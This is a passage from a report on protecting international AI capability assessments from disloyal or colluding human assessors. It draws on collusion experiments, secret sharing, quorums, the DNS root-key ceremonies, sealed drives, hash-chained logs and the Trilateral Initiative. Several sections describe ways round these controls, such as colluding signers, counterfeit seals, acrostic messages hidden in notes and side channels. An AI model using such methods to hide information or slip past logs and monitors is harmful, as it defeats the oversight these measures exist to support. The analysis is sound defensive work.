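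In a later experiment, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch added a second person on the briber's side. This reduced bribes when people played repeatedly but made no difference when they played once. Two people in a foreign ministry might therefore find it harder to decide on a bribe than one person would, but this is weak evidence about whether two assessors are harder to bribe than one.

Conversation may explain the difference. Horten notes in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, a student paper, that partners could talk to each other in the two experiments where corruption increased. Talking lets someone find out whether a partner is willing to take part and helps the two agree on an excuse. Assessors still need to be able to talk while they work, so that each can ask what the other is doing, but they could score the tests separately. Each would decide which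 of the hundred programs the model had broken into and hand in the marks before seeing the other's.

The evidence for separate scoring is modest. On Leib and colleagues' scale, groups that made one joint decision scored 50, and groups whose members reported separately at the same time scored 34. Once the researchers allowed for other differences between the experiments, the gap was well within what chance could produce. Even if separate scoring doesn't change how assessors behave, it shows which programs they disagree about, so a third person can recheck those.

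### Pairing people with opposite interests

Rivals should make better partners than friends if shared gain and fellow feeling encourage cheating. *Similarity increases collaborative cheating* (Irlenbusch, Mussweiler and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence on fellow feeling from two studies with 1,080 participants. A sense of similarity tended to increase cheating when the setting drew attention to the partner, and to reduce it when it drew attention to the people the cheating would hurt. A code of conduct that stressed what a firm's employees had in common also led to more cheating than one that stressed what they shared with the rest of society.

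This is a reason to avoid team-building exercises that encourage assessors to think of themselves as a close group. It also suggests that pairing people from the same profession may be a problem even if their nationalities differ. Two machine-learning engineers from rival states may have studied at the same university and have more in common with each other than with the officials who sent them.

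The evidence is mixed on whether people lie more when they share the gain. Weisel and Shalvi found much less lying when one partner had no stake, but Leib and colleagues found no significant difference overall between groups whose members gained equally and those whose members gained unequally. In many of the unequal groups, however, everyone still gained something, whereas a true rival loses when the lie succeeds. The result from Leib and colleagues is therefore only weak evidence against pairing rivals.

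Partners from rival states may also find it socially easier to check each other, because they have less goodwill to lose. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) had people report their own performance on a task to a leader, who could choose whether to verify the report. People saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, competent and trustworthy, and this goodwill carried over into a later game involving money. It arose when cheating benefited both the person and the leader, but not when cheating harmed the leader. Among colleagues, then, people can lose goodwill by checking even when checking is their job.

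"Rival" has to mean a rival in the case at hand. Of the ten possible pairs among the hypothetical team's five assessors, two share an interest in the finding. The host and its customer would both prefer a finding of low hazard, and the accuser and the lagging state would both prefer one of high hazard. The body could forbid these pairs from scoring tests together.

Handling the weights requires a different list of pairs. The lagging state and the customer state want opposite findings, but neither has a leading model of its own and both might want a copy, so they should not be left alone together with the weights. Even the host and the accuser may share an interest in leniency.

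The partners' home countries could also matter. Weisel, Ludwig and colleagues, in *Corrupt Collaboration Around the Globe*, studied about 11,500 people in 20 countries. In countries with more political fraud, tax evasion and corruption, people who were honest alone were more likely to become dishonest with a partner. Choosing partners on this basis would be unwise, because a country's average is a poor guide to how one carefully selected official will behave, and a state whose nationals were listed as untrustworthy would have a good excuse to reject the team's finding.

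### Changing partners

Organisations often rotate partners so that nobody has time to build a corrupt relationship. Gross, Leib and colleagues (2018), in *Ethical Free Riding*, tested rotation on 372 people in Amsterdam. The dice rolls appeared on the players' screens, so the researchers knew who lied about them, and money that pairs won by lying came out of a donation to charity. Some players kept the same partner for 30 rounds, others had to change every three rounds, and a third group could choose whether to change.

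Players were less likely to copy a partner's lying when they had to keep changing partners. With a fixed partner, they were 39 per cent more likely to lie after the partner had lied than after the partner had been honest. With changing partners, they were 8 per cent less likely to lie after a partner had lied than after one had been honest. Rotation also made liars worse at coordinating, as only 9 per cent of lies earned the maximum payment, compared with 38 per cent among fixed partners.

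The total damage fell much less. Pairs who had to rotate gained about 15 per cent less from lying than fixed pairs, and chance could explain the difference. With only eight separate sessions of rotating players, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, but it gives no reason to expect rotation alone to solve the problem.

Letting people choose their partners brought liars together. When both members of a pair lied, they asked to separate only 3.5 per cent of the time. Honest players didn't necessarily avoid liars either. Honest first players asked to leave in 46 per cent of cases if the partner had matched none of their numbers, but in only 11 per cent if the partner had matched all three, which almost never happens without lying. Gross and colleagues use the term "ethical free riding" for people who report truthfully themselves but profit from a partner's lies.

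An assessor could do the same. The customer state's assessor might never alter a score, but might never question the host's assessor about a suspiciously short time limit either. This behaviour would be hard to punish because the silent assessor has broken no obvious rule. A body could require assessors to record any doubt about a partner's choices, so that failing to do so would be a breach.

The dice games don't capture the risk that random rotation will at some point pair two people who want to copy the weights. They may need only one session together, whereas slanting a finding may take many small acts of cooperation. If the body picks one of the ten possible pairs at random for each session, it has a 20 per cent chance of picking one of the two pairs who share an interest in the finding. Over ten sessions, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89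 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to two people who both want the weights. The body should therefore remove the risky pairs first, draw at random from the rest, and announce the result only shortly before the session.

Rotation can also make odd commands harder to catch, because a new partner may not know what normal work on this model looks like. The cricket results, however, support rotation, since neutral umpires had the most influence on colleagues they had never worked with. A reasonable compromise would be to change the pairs often but draw them all from one group that trains together on the same equipment.

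### When the second person stops looking

Two honest people can also fail because each relies on the other. After many checks that find nothing wrong, people easily start signing off without looking. In August 2007, crews at Minot air base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised. Several people should have checked the missiles in that time. The Air Force blamed declining adherence to weapons-handling standards.

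Rank makes this worse. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. In 31 of them, crew members failed to monitor or challenge an error, even though they had every reason to want their colleague to get it right. The captain was usually flying, so the person who should have spoken up was usually a subordinate. In an AI assessment, a junior official from a small state would probably find it at least as hard to contradict a famous researcher about how to run a test.

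Pairs may also cover for each other. In January 2014, the Air Force revealed that officers at Malmstrom, a Minuteman missile base in Montana, had been sharing answers to their proficiency tests. At one point it had suspended 92 officers, about half of the base's launch crews, on suspicion of cheating or of knowing about it and staying silent. Nobody had misused a launch key, but the two-person rule assumes that each officer knows the procedures well enough to catch the other's mistakes, and the Air Force used the tests to make sure of that.

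In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security. Each new guard might be disloyal, and guards who know that others are watching may watch less carefully. Managers who feel safer may also take more risks.

Two reviewers can catch fewer slanted choices than one if working as a pair makes each less vigilant. Suppose a single reviewer catches 80 per cent of slanted choices. Two equally alert reviewers, working independently, would catch 1 − 0.2<sup>2</sup>, or 96 per cent. If each relaxes and catches only half, together they catch 75 per cent, which is worse than one alert reviewer. To match that reviewer, each would have to catch about 55 per cent. Sagan's argument doesn't establish that vigilance falls this far in practice, and in many pairs it may hardly fall at all.

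An AI body could measure how well pairs catch mistakes by planting harmless errors, such as a wrong time limit in a practice test, and counting how many each pair finds. This would also help assessors stay alert by giving them something to find. To reduce deference, the body could have the junior partner speak and score first, and avoid pairing people when one can influence the other's career.

Separate reporting lines help prevent both silence and collusion. Each partner would send a short report to a different official after every session, even when nothing had gone wrong. A routine report is less of an accusation than a special one, so the writer should lose less goodwill by sending it. Leib suggests that organisations should forgive people who report wrongdoing they took part in, and should act on small lies before they spread. Forgiveness would help an assessor who had approved one improper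 change and feared being blackmailed into approving more. It would need limits, because otherwise someone could steal the weights and escape punishment by confessing.

Either partner can still block the work by refusing to take part. A list of approved substitutes solves this when several people have the necessary skills. But if only the host's assessor and the accuser's assessor understand the model, there may be no suitable substitute for either.

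## Splitting keys and setting quorums

A quorum reduces dependence on any one person. The body names n people and lets any k of them act together, so the work can continue when someone is ill or refuses to help. Substitutes are also easier to find than under the two-person rule, because a key holder only has to help open the machine and doesn't need to understand the model. But a key holder who doesn't understand the model can't tell whether the people at the terminal are misusing it, so the body would still need two competent assessors there.

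### Dividing a key into shares

Ordinary locks can enforce a quorum, but the number of locks grows quickly. In one puzzle, eleven scientists must lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. Every possible group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Five assessors with a quorum of three would need only ten locks, and each would carry six keys, but locks can't stop someone from copying a computer file.

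Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* describes the puzzle and introduces a much neater method. The body first encrypts the evidence, so that nobody can read it without a key, which is a large number. It then divides the key into shares.

Suppose the key is 7 and any two of five assessors should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 7 + 3x, which has a height of 7 at x = 0. The first assessor receives the line's height at x = 1, which is 10. The others receive the heights at x = 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 13, 16, 19 and 22. If the first and third assessors meet, they can work out that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step. Going back one step from 10 gives them the key, 7. The first assessor alone can't do this, because lines of every slope pass through a single point.

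With ordinary whole numbers, a single share reveals some information about the key. The second assessor knows that 13 is the key plus twice the slope, so the key must be odd. Shamir's method avoids this by using numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with the 11 numbers from 0 to 10, the five shares become 10, 2, 5, 8 and 0. Each of the 11 possible keys fits the second assessor's share with exactly one slope, so the share reveals nothing about the key. Real systems do the same with a very large prime number instead of 11.

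For a quorum of k, the computer uses a curve with k − 1 random coefficients:

q(x) = S + a<sub>1</sub>x + a<sub>2</sub>x<sup>2</sup> + … + a<sub>k−1</sub>x<sup>k−1</sup>

S is the key, and the i-th person's share is q(i), which gives one point on the curve. Any k points determine the curve and therefore S, while k − 1 points leave every possible key equally likely. More computing power doesn't help a thief who has fewer than k shares, because those shares contain no information about the key.

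This guarantee covers only the shares. The whole key also exists on the machine that creates the shares and, briefly, on the machine that combines them. A disloyal assessor who controls either machine can copy the key without accomplices. A sealed device that generates the key and never displays it reduces this risk. In some systems, each holder uses a share to do part of the decryption and software combines the results, so nobody ever rebuilds the key.

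When an assessor leaves, the body can issue new shares of the same key from a new random curve. A thief who stole one share before the change and two afterwards could not combine them. But three former assessors who kept their old shares could still rebuild the key, so after a large turnover the body should also encrypt the evidence with a new key and destroy the old copies.

### Counting disloyal assessors

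If each of n people has the same chance p of being disloyal, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least k are disloyal is:

P(at least k) = Σ<sub>i=k</sub><sup>n</sup> C(n, i) p<sup>i</sup>(1 − p)<sup>n−i</sup>

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. The formula adds up the chances of exactly k disloyal people, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n.

If five assessors each have a 2 per cent chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 9.6 per cent. This is the risk if anyone can open the machine alone. The risk falls to 0.38 per cent with a quorum of two, and to 0.008 per cent, or about 1 in 13,000, with a quorum of three.

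All the input probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often international assessors are disloyal. The results for high quorums are the most sensitive to errors in these guesses. If the true figure were 10 per cent instead of 2, a fivefold difference, the risk with a quorum of three would be 0.86 per cent, about 110 times the original estimate.

The formula counts disloyal people whether or not they would conspire, so it may overstate the risk. Three assessors who each want the weights for a different government may never discover one another, or may not trust one another enough to conspire. But the experiments on pairs suggest that a disloyal assessor can recruit an honest one, which would make the formula too optimistic.

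### When one state controls several people

A larger error comes from assuming that assessors are compromised independently. If one state has a 2 per cent chance of having recruited all five assessors, the risk is at least 2 per cent whether the quorum is one, three or five. For a quorum of three, that is about 250 times the risk in the independent case, even though the key shares and the quorum rule are the same.

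This is the best quantitative argument for mixing nationalities. A government that employs all five assessors can order all of them at once. If they come from five states, a government that wants to control all five has to recruit four foreigners, some of whom work for its rivals. If each government independently has a 2 per cent chance of telling its own assessor to steal the weights, the risk with a quorum of three returns to 0.008 per cent.

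The body could get some of this benefit with fewer states by capping each state's key holders below the quorum. If two assessors come from one state, two from another and one from a third, any theft needs at least two of the three governments. If each government again has a 2 per cent chance of ordering a theft, the risk is about 0.12 per cent. Three assessors from one state could meet the quorum alone, which would raise the risk above 2 per cent. The cap should treat close allies as one state, since they may act together.

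Choosing assessors of different nationalities doesn't guarantee that they are independent, however. One intelligence service could break into the phones of all five assessors or bribe people from several states. If the assessors all keep their shares on the same model of device, one hidden flaw could expose every share.

### Once the machine is open

The quorum controls when the machine can be opened, but it cannot stop assessors from disclosing what they have already read. If all five assessors study the company's training methods, the risk of a leak is again 9.6 per cent, even if all five were needed to open the machine. The weights remain better protected because nobody can memorise them. Mixing nationalities makes it harder for assessors to steal the weights together, but, as on any mixed team, it lets more governments learn what their assessors remember.

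The body can avoid some of this by separating the key holders from the readers. Five people from five states could open the machine together, but only two of them, the assessors, would read the evidence. If each assessor has a 2 per cent chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one of them is disloyal is about 4 per cent. But the other states would find it harder to trust a finding when only two people have read the evidence, and the elected members of the Security Council made a similar complaint about Iraq's declaration.

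### Absence and refusal

A higher quorum makes theft harder but makes honest work easier to interrupt. For a quorum of k, Shamir recommends splitting the key into 2k − 1 shares. With a quorum of three and five shares, the holders can lose two shares and still recover the key, and a thief who steals two learns nothing about it.

The table compares the possible quorums for five people. It keeps the 2 per cent chance of disloyalty and adds a 10 per cent chance that each person is absent or refuses on a given day, independently of the others.

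| Quorum | Chance that enough people are disloyal to open it | Chance that enough people take part | Refusals needed to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 99.999% | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 99.95% | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 99.1% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 91.9% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003% | 59.0% | 1 |

Raising the quorum from three to five reduces a calculated risk that is already tiny, but it causes two in five sessions to fail. The actual gain in secrecy would be even smaller, because a state that had recruited every keyholder would defeat either quorum.

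### Quorums for rival blocs

Rival states may not accept a rule that lets the other side's key holders open the machine without them. A bloc quorum prevents this by requiring a minimum number of key holders from each side. For example, two blocs might have three key holders each, with two from each bloc needed to open the machine.

Secret sharing can enforce this rule too. The computer first divides the key into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. On the 11-number clock, a key of 7 might become 4 and 3, and someone who knows only one of them learns nothing about the key. The computer then splits the 4 among the first bloc's three members, so that any two can recover it, and does the same with the 3 for the second bloc.

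If each member again has a 10 per cent chance of being absent, at least two of a bloc's three members turn up 97.2 per cent of the time. Both blocs do so 0.972<sup>2</sup>, or about 94 per cent, of the time. A simple quorum of any four of the six members would be met slightly more often, 98 per cent of the time. But a united bloc trying to steal the weights would need to recruit only one person from the other side under the simple rule, and two under the bloc rule.

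The 94 per cent figure holds only if people miss sessions by accident. A government can keep the machine closed by ordering two members of its bloc to stay away. If each side's government has a 20 per cent chance of giving that order, the chance of opening the machine falls to about 60 per cent. The host state would have a strong reason to use this veto because it gains from delay.

Switching back to a simple quorum would leave each bloc with a veto. With six key holders in two blocs of three, the quorum must be at least four to stop one bloc from opening the machine alone, so either bloc can keep it shut by staying away. Adding a seventh, neutral key holder and requiring four of the seven removes the veto, because either bloc can then open the machine with the neutral holder but not alone. If one bloc boycotts, the other four people all have to turn up, which happens 66 per cent of the time.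 The neutral holder would come under great pressure from both sides.

The five assessors in the example form a group of this kind, with two on each side of the finding and one neutral. Under a quorum of three, neither pair can open the machine or block access to it without help. The sides are different for theft of the weights, because the lagging state, the customer state and the state with no stake may all lack a leading model, and together they make up a quorum. To stop those three from acting alone, the body could require at least one of the three key holders to come from the host or the accuser. The host and the accuser could then block access only if both refused.

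Where the states insist on a veto, they can still discourage its use. The treaty could require the company to pause training if the host's key holders fail to appear by a deadline. The accuser's absence would not trigger the pause, since the accuser could then stop its competitor simply by not attending. The same problem arises, with more at stake, in proposals for several states to jointly control AI chips.

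### The internet's root key

A quorum drawn from many countries already guards one of the internet's most important keys. The Domain Name System translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let computers detect forged answers. Trust in those signatures starts from a single root key. ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates the system, normally holds four ceremonies a year to use the key, alternating between secure sites in Virginia and California. It had reached ceremony 63 by 12 November 2026, according to *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) from IANA, the ICANN function that manages the key.

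Tamper-resistant devices hold the key, and the people at the ceremony never see it. Each site has seven outside volunteers called cryptographic officers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven officers' smart cards to activate a device, and enough officers must stay while it is active. The cards remain on site in safe deposit boxes, and each officer takes home the metal key to one box (RIPE NCC, 2020).

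Secret sharing protects the backup. Seven other volunteers hold shares of the key that decrypts it, and any five can rebuild that key. The encrypted backup stays at the secure sites, so five disloyal volunteers would still have to break in or find help inside to get the root key.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 active volunteers from 17 countries. The seven who hold backup shares include two Americans and one person from China. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* says the organisers look for geographic and cultural diversity but set no national quotas. They exclude anyone who works for ICANN, its affiliate that operates the key, or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. This separates the volunteers from the organisations most able to misuse the key. An AI body might similarly exclude employees of the AI company involved.

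The organisers also plan for absences by trying to bring at least four officers to each ceremony, IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* explains, although three are enough. If each officer had a 10 per cent chance of being absent, inviting a fourth would raise the chance of a quorum from 73 to 95 per cent. Backup holders must prove once a year that they still have their shares, typically by sending a photograph of the share with a secret phrase. If more than one share goes missing, the organisers start planning a new split, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*; a third loss would make the backup unusable.

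In February 2020, the necessary people came to the ceremony, but a safe would not open. A locksmith had to break in while staff worried that the officers would fly home before the work was finished. The ceremony took place four days late, according to an IANA presentation (2020).

Weeks later the pandemic kept almost everyone at home. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* acknowledges that spreading the officers around the world, which normally reduces risk, had become a serious obstacle. Domain Incite reported that the officers for the California site lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States. Their absences had a common cause, so having seven officers instead of three helped little.

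The organisers considered drilling open the deposit boxes, according to The Register (2020). Instead, four officers wrapped their metal keys in opaque material and posted them in tamper-evident bags to four different ICANN employees. The officers watched online in April as the staff opened the bags. The seven people in the building produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

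This kept the system running, but it gave one organisation's employees the means to activate the key. On a technical mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) had warned that using the officers' credentials without them present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. Davies (2020) replied for IANA in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that confidence also came from outside audits and from letting anyone watch.

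An AI body could not fully copy that answer, because it can't broadcast a session that displays hazardous evidence. It would also have to expect travel bans, sanctions and refused visas between rival states, so it should decide in advance who may stand in for an absent key holder. Each substitute should come from the same state as the absent holder or from another state that the holder's government accepts. If a quorum depends on metal boxes, whoever controls the building may be able to bypass it by drilling them open, and both root-key sites are in the United States. Shares that the holders take home are harder for the host state to seize all at once.

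The root key is weaker evidence of how well split keys guard against disloyalty, because its guardians are volunteers who generally want the internet to work, whereas some AI assessors may have orders to steal or obstruct.

### The cryptographers who lost a key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had to rerun its 2025 election because it had required every key holder to help decrypt the result. Members voted online from 17 October to 16 November for three directors and four officers. The voting software, Helios, gave three trustees separate keys. Two used theirs, but the third, Moti Yung, had permanently lost his, so nobody could recover the tally. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that the association ran the election again from 21 November to 20 December.

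The association had chosen the strict rule so that no two trustees could secretly decrypt individual votes. According to heise online's *WTF*, the association had apparently thought collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. For the rerun, the association required only two of three keys, wrote clearer procedures for trustees and replaced Yung, who had resigned.

A reader commenting on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, pointed out that the new two-of-three rule allowed the collusion that the old rule was meant to prevent. Another reader suggested three of five. With the same illustrative probabilities as before, three of three succeeds 73 per cent of the time, two of three 97 per cent, and three of five 99 per cent. Three of five still takes three people to abuse, and its risk of having enough disloyal trustees is 0.008 per cent, compared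 with 0.12 per cent for two of three. However, it requires finding two more trustworthy people.

The public election page showed which trustee's contribution was missing. An AI body could publish the same information about its key holders without revealing any evidence. That would help it apply a deadline for refusals, but it would not show whether someone had lost a key or was only pretending. The association could ask its members to vote again, but an AI body that locked away its only record of a test might be unable to repeat the test because the company had since changed or deleted the model.

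Extra copies don't help if they all fail together. In March 2026, the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 electronic votes because three previously working USB sticks had all become unreadable. If each stick had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million, so a common cause is much more likely. Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), by a security researcher who had spent years looking for flaws in the voting system, suggests that somebody may have entered wrong PINs until the sticks erased themselves, though this is a guess. A criminal investigation was under way when the article appeared.

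An AI body could reduce this risk by keeping the shares on different kinds of devices in different places and testing them before each assessment. It could also split a backup key among a second group, as the root key's guardians do, but a hostile state could then try to recruit people from that group too.

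## Logged joint access to sensitive material

Splitting a key controls who can open a store of evidence, but not what they do with the evidence afterwards. Joint custody goes further, because no party can open or move an item unless another party takes part or knows about it, and a log lists every access. The IAEA's seal on the Libyan bomb drawings was a simple form of joint custody.

### One drive, from sealing to resealing

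In the hypothetical case, the capability test produces a folder of working attacks, which the assessors save on an encrypted drive. As soon as the test ends, the host's and accuser's assessors register the drive by recording its serial number and calculating a digital fingerprint of its contents, as the IAEA did with the Iraqi hard drives. They then lock the drive in a container, and each adds a numbered seal. The fingerprint protects the finding from slanting, because nobody can swap in weaker attacks without changing it. None of these steps help if someone copied the files before the assessors registered the drive.

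An assessor who later wants to use the drive submits a written request. It names the people who will attend, the files they need and the purpose, such as confirming that attacks 12, 31 and 77 work. A narrow purpose makes it harder to gather intelligence beyond the mandate because observers can compare it with what the assessor does, whereas "further analysis" would justify opening almost any file.

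Two parties with opposing interests must approve any request to access the drive, so an assessor can't access it alone and leak its contents. Either party can also block the work by refusing. The body could limit this by requiring written reasons for a refusal within two days and letting a neutral official overrule it. Approvers who see dozens of similar requests may stop reading them.

Both parties check the seals and the fingerprint before anyone opens a file. If either has changed, the change happened after the previous check, which narrows down who could have made it. The fingerprint detects alteration but not copying, so a thief who can counterfeit the seals could copy the drive unnoticed.

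The assessors then work on a computer with no network connection, radio or usable ports, in a room without phones or cameras. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms, as Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford. These precautions make leaking harder, but blocking every electromagnetic signal is much more difficult than disconnecting a computer from a network. The computer should also log each command so that a third assessor can repeat a disputed test.

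Assessors can easily carry information out in their notes. The accuser's assessor could hide a message in the first letters of an ordinary paragraph. The host's assessor, checking those notes, could delete a sentence because it is embarrassing and claim it is dangerous. The body can avoid much of this by replacing notes with a form. Ten yes-or-no boxes carry at most ten bits, whereas a page of prose can describe a working attack. Anything that doesn't fit on the form goes into the container with the drive.

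At the end of a session, the two parties wipe the computer, check the drive's fingerprint again and apply new seals. If they forget to wipe the computer, an unsealed copy of the material stays on it. Both sign a log entry that lists the people, times, files, seal numbers and any disagreement. If one refuses to sign, the other records the refusal, so nobody can keep a session out of the log by withholding a signature. Two assessors who collude can still sign a false entry.

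### How a tamper-evident log works

Someone could quietly replace a page in an ordinary log. A hash chain makes this detectable by giving each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the entry before it:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub>, m<sub>i</sub>)

Here m<sub>i</sub> is the text of entry i, h<sub>i</sub> is its fingerprint, and H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a number of fixed length.

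In a toy version, you get each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the number of files the assessors opened, and keeping the last two digits. Suppose the chain starts at 10 and the assessors open 3 files in the first session. The first fingerprint is 7 × 10 + 3, or 73. In the second session they open 12 files, and 7 × 73 + 12 is 523, so the next fingerprint is 23. Later, someone changes the 12 to a 2 to hide that they opened ten extra files.

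| Session | Files opened | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 73 | 73 |
| 2 | 12, changed to 2 | 23 | 13 |
| 3 | 5 | 66 | 96 |

Anyone who wrote down the original 66 can now tell that the log has changed. Two-digit fingerprints are too short for real use, because the culprit could bring the last one back to 66 by also changing the third entry from 5 files to 75. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2<sup>256</sup> possible outputs. There is no publicly known practical way to find a substitute entry that gives the same fingerprint.

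The person who keeps the log can still alter an entry, recalculate every later fingerprint, and present a consistent false version ending in 96. The host's assessor and the accuser's should therefore each take away a copy of the latest fingerprint after every session. As rivals, they probably wouldn't agree to conceal the original 66, though two allies might.

A fingerprint of the log can show that entries are missing but can't restore them, so the rivals should also hold full copies of the log. The IAEA had no outside copies of its South African inspection files when it lost some and shredded others.

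An access log is itself sensitive. It shows which files the assessors keep returning to, which suggests which files contain the company's best ideas. It also names the people with access, whom an intelligence service might try to recruit. Automatic records can reveal even more. Harack and colleagues warn that readings of a chip's power use, taken a thousand times a second, can carry data out of a protected machine. To reduce these risks, the rivals could encrypt their full copies of the log, split the key between them, and leave only the fingerprints readable.

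The same method could cover a whole data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would fingerprint all the data entering or leaving and send only the fingerprints to the inspecting state. An optical splitter would give the host an identical copy of the signal sent to the inspectors, so the host could confirm that no secrets were leaving with the fingerprints. The host would keep the data itself and produce it in a secure facility if the inspectors challenged a fingerprint. The two sides would not need a processor they both trusted. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they estimate that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

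They also calculate how many records the inspectors would have to check. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. This works well against a host that cheats often, but if only one record in a million is false, the same 3,200 checks have about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. A single false record may be enough to hide the theft of a training method.

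A log deters people who fear being identified and helps investigators afterwards, but even a perfect log doesn't stop a theft in progress. If an attack leaks and only two assessors opened the file describing it, they are obvious suspects, along with any company staff who saw it. However, an assessor who steals on a government's orders may expect a reward at home, and someone who uses a hidden camera leaves a log that looks normal.

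### What people remember

A log can record which files an assessor opened, but not what the assessor remembers. Harack and colleagues point out that people can verifiably wipe a computer's memory but not a human's. They suggest barring assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years afterwards. That would be awkward for assessors on secondment, who already work for a state. An extreme version would keep assessors in isolated, monitored locations for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases.

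The body could instead divide the material so that nobody reads all of it. Suppose a training method has three essential parts and each of three assessors reads a different one. If each assessor has an independent 2 per cent chance of being disloyal, the chance that all three are disloyal is 0.0008 per cent, compared with a 2 per cent chance of a full leak if one assessor reads everything. But the chance that at least one part leaks rises to about 6 per cent, and a good engineer may be able to guess the rest from that part. The assessors would also find it harder to judge a method that none of them had seen in full.

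Showing only extracts limits what each reader learns, but the host must not choose the extracts. The host could first hand over a fingerprint of every page, which commits it to the contents without revealing them. To pick the pages fairly, each side chooses a long secret number and gives the other side the number's fingerprint. They then reveal the numbers and use the sum to select the pages. If 5 pages out of 200 describe a forbidden method, an assessor who reads 40 random pages has a 68 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them, but can still remember a fifth of the document.

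An information barrier goes furthest, because people never see the material. A machine examines it and reports only an agreed answer.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA spent six years developing an information barrier for nuclear weapon material under the Trilateral Initiative, which they announced in September 1996. Both countries had more plutonium and highly enriched uranium than their weapons programmes needed, and they wanted to place some of it under permanent IAEA monitoring. The United States had already submitted 12 tonnes for IAEA inspection, but could withdraw it at any time.

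Some of the material was still in the form of weapon parts, so ordinary measurements could have revealed secret designs to inspectors from states without nuclear weapons.

Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project throughout, describes in *The Trilateral Initiative* how the parties decided what to verify. They considered checking that each object was a real warhead of a particular model, or following warheads from the moment they came off their missiles. They chose an easier option, in which the IAEA would accept objects with secret shapes and compositions without trying to establish that they had come from warheads.

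They first looked for an instrument that could make the necessary measurements without picking up any secrets, but found none. They therefore decided to put sensitive instruments inside a closed system that would answer three questions, which Mayhew (2021) lists in *Verification Is Possible*:

1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is it weapons-grade plutonium?
3. Is there more of it than a set minimum?

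For the first two questions, the system measured gamma rays, whose energies differ between isotopes (forms of an element with different atomic weights). Plutonium counted as weapons-grade if it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. For the third, the system calculated the mass from the gamma-ray results and a neutron count. Inspectors saw only a green light for yes or a red light for no, and the system shut down if anyone opened it while it was in secure mode.

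The parties agreed to fix the minimum mass for each site in advance. Inspectors who could change it freely would soon learn the secret mass. If they knew only that it lay within a range of 8 kilograms, each yes-or-no answer could halve that range, so ten answers would narrow it to about 8 grams.

The barrier also blocked information that inspectors would have liked. According to Shea, the IAEA would have learned far less through it than from routine plutonium inspections. A green light on all three questions meant that the container held enough weapons-grade plutonium, but did not show that the plutonium had come from a weapon.

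### Who can trust the box?

The inspectors also had to trust the device's indicator lights. The host fears that the device will secretly store or transmit its measurements, while the inspectors fear that someone has rigged it to show green regardless of what it measures. Each side therefore wants to be the last to examine the device alone. Arms controllers call the inspectors' half of this problem authentication.

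If the IAEA had supplied the equipment, the United States and Russia would have examined it by methods they would not disclose. Mayhew explains that they might then have rejected it without giving a reason, or never returned it. If they had accepted it, the IAEA would have had to make sure they had not tampered with it. Equipment supplied by the host would have raised the same doubt about tampering from the start. And once a device has measured secret material, the host has good reason never to let inspectors take it apart.

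The parties agreed to design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together. Random selection could also help. The host might supply ten identical devices, and the inspectors might take apart nine, chosen at random, before any device had measured anything secret. A single rigged device would have a 10 per cent chance of being the one left in use. This works only if the inspectors can recognise a rigged device.

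By 2002 the parties had essentially agreed on arrangements for storage sites at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, reports that they had negotiated a model legal agreement between 1999 and 2001. The parties' final report found "no technical problem that would prevent" the IAEA from doing the work. But they had not finished authenticating the equipment, agreed on costs or settled when material could leave monitoring. Their method also covered only plutonium.

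The project then ended for political reasons. A separate American-Russian agreement on plutonium in 2000 had already drawn attention away from it, and the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in it than their predecessors. In Shea's words, they decided to "call it a success, and walk away". Neither country ever submitted any material under the scheme.

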